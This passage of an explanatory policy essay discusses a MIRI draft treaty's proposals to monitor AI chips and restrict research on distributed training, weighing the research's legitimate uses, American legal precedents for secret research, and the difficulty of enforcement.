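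The duty would be most useful in domestic laws and in the early stages of a treaty, before inspectors had access to data centres. The full MIRI draft gives inspectors that access. It would still let customers in non-member countries rent cloud companies' chips under monitoring, although MIRI suggests that members could ban this if necessary. These rules would not cover chips that a violator owns and keeps at undeclared sites.

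### Restricting research on distributed training

The MIRI draft would also limit the research that makes hidden networks more effective. It would restrict work on distributed or decentralised methods that could allow someone to develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and on methods designed to evade its compute thresholds. The technical body would decide which projects to monitor and which to prohibit. Member states could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research, or provide chips for it. For approved training runs above 10^22 FLOP, developers could use only techniques on an official list.

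Researchers have already published much of what a small network would need, including DiLoCo and SparseLoCo, and a treaty cannot undo that. Restricting research could do more to prevent large hidden networks. Nobody has yet shown how to merge hundreds of replicas efficiently over slow connections, and a method for doing so would make Rahman's larger networks much cheaper. Slowing research on algorithms in general would also keep the treaty's limits useful for longer. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. Another advance of that size could make the limits obsolete almost at once.

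But much of the same research has ordinary uses, such as keeping a large training run going when chips fail or spreading it over several sites to get enough electricity. Kryś and colleagues add that decentralised methods could train a model on data that hospitals, carmakers and others are unwilling or not allowed to share, without moving it. Governments could also cooperate on a model while keeping their citizens' data in their own countries. A broad ban would give up these benefits, and without an exemption it might hinder studies like Rahman's, which help governments prepare for violations.

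Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is controversial and "normally a bad idea", and try to keep the restrictions narrow. They cite precedents from American law. Since 1946, information about nuclear weapons has been secret from the moment someone produces it, even outside government. The government has also used export rules to limit work on encryption and imposed secrecy on patent applications. These precedents do not settle whether the restrictions would be lawful. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether such secrecy violates free speech.

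Enforcement would be harder still. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and probably only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. Governments could keep in touch with a group that small. But many others also research distributed training, including university groups, startups and open projects whose members may live in countries outside the treaty. *The Closing Window* points out that even a government with no secret research programme could have trouble proving to its rivals that it has none.
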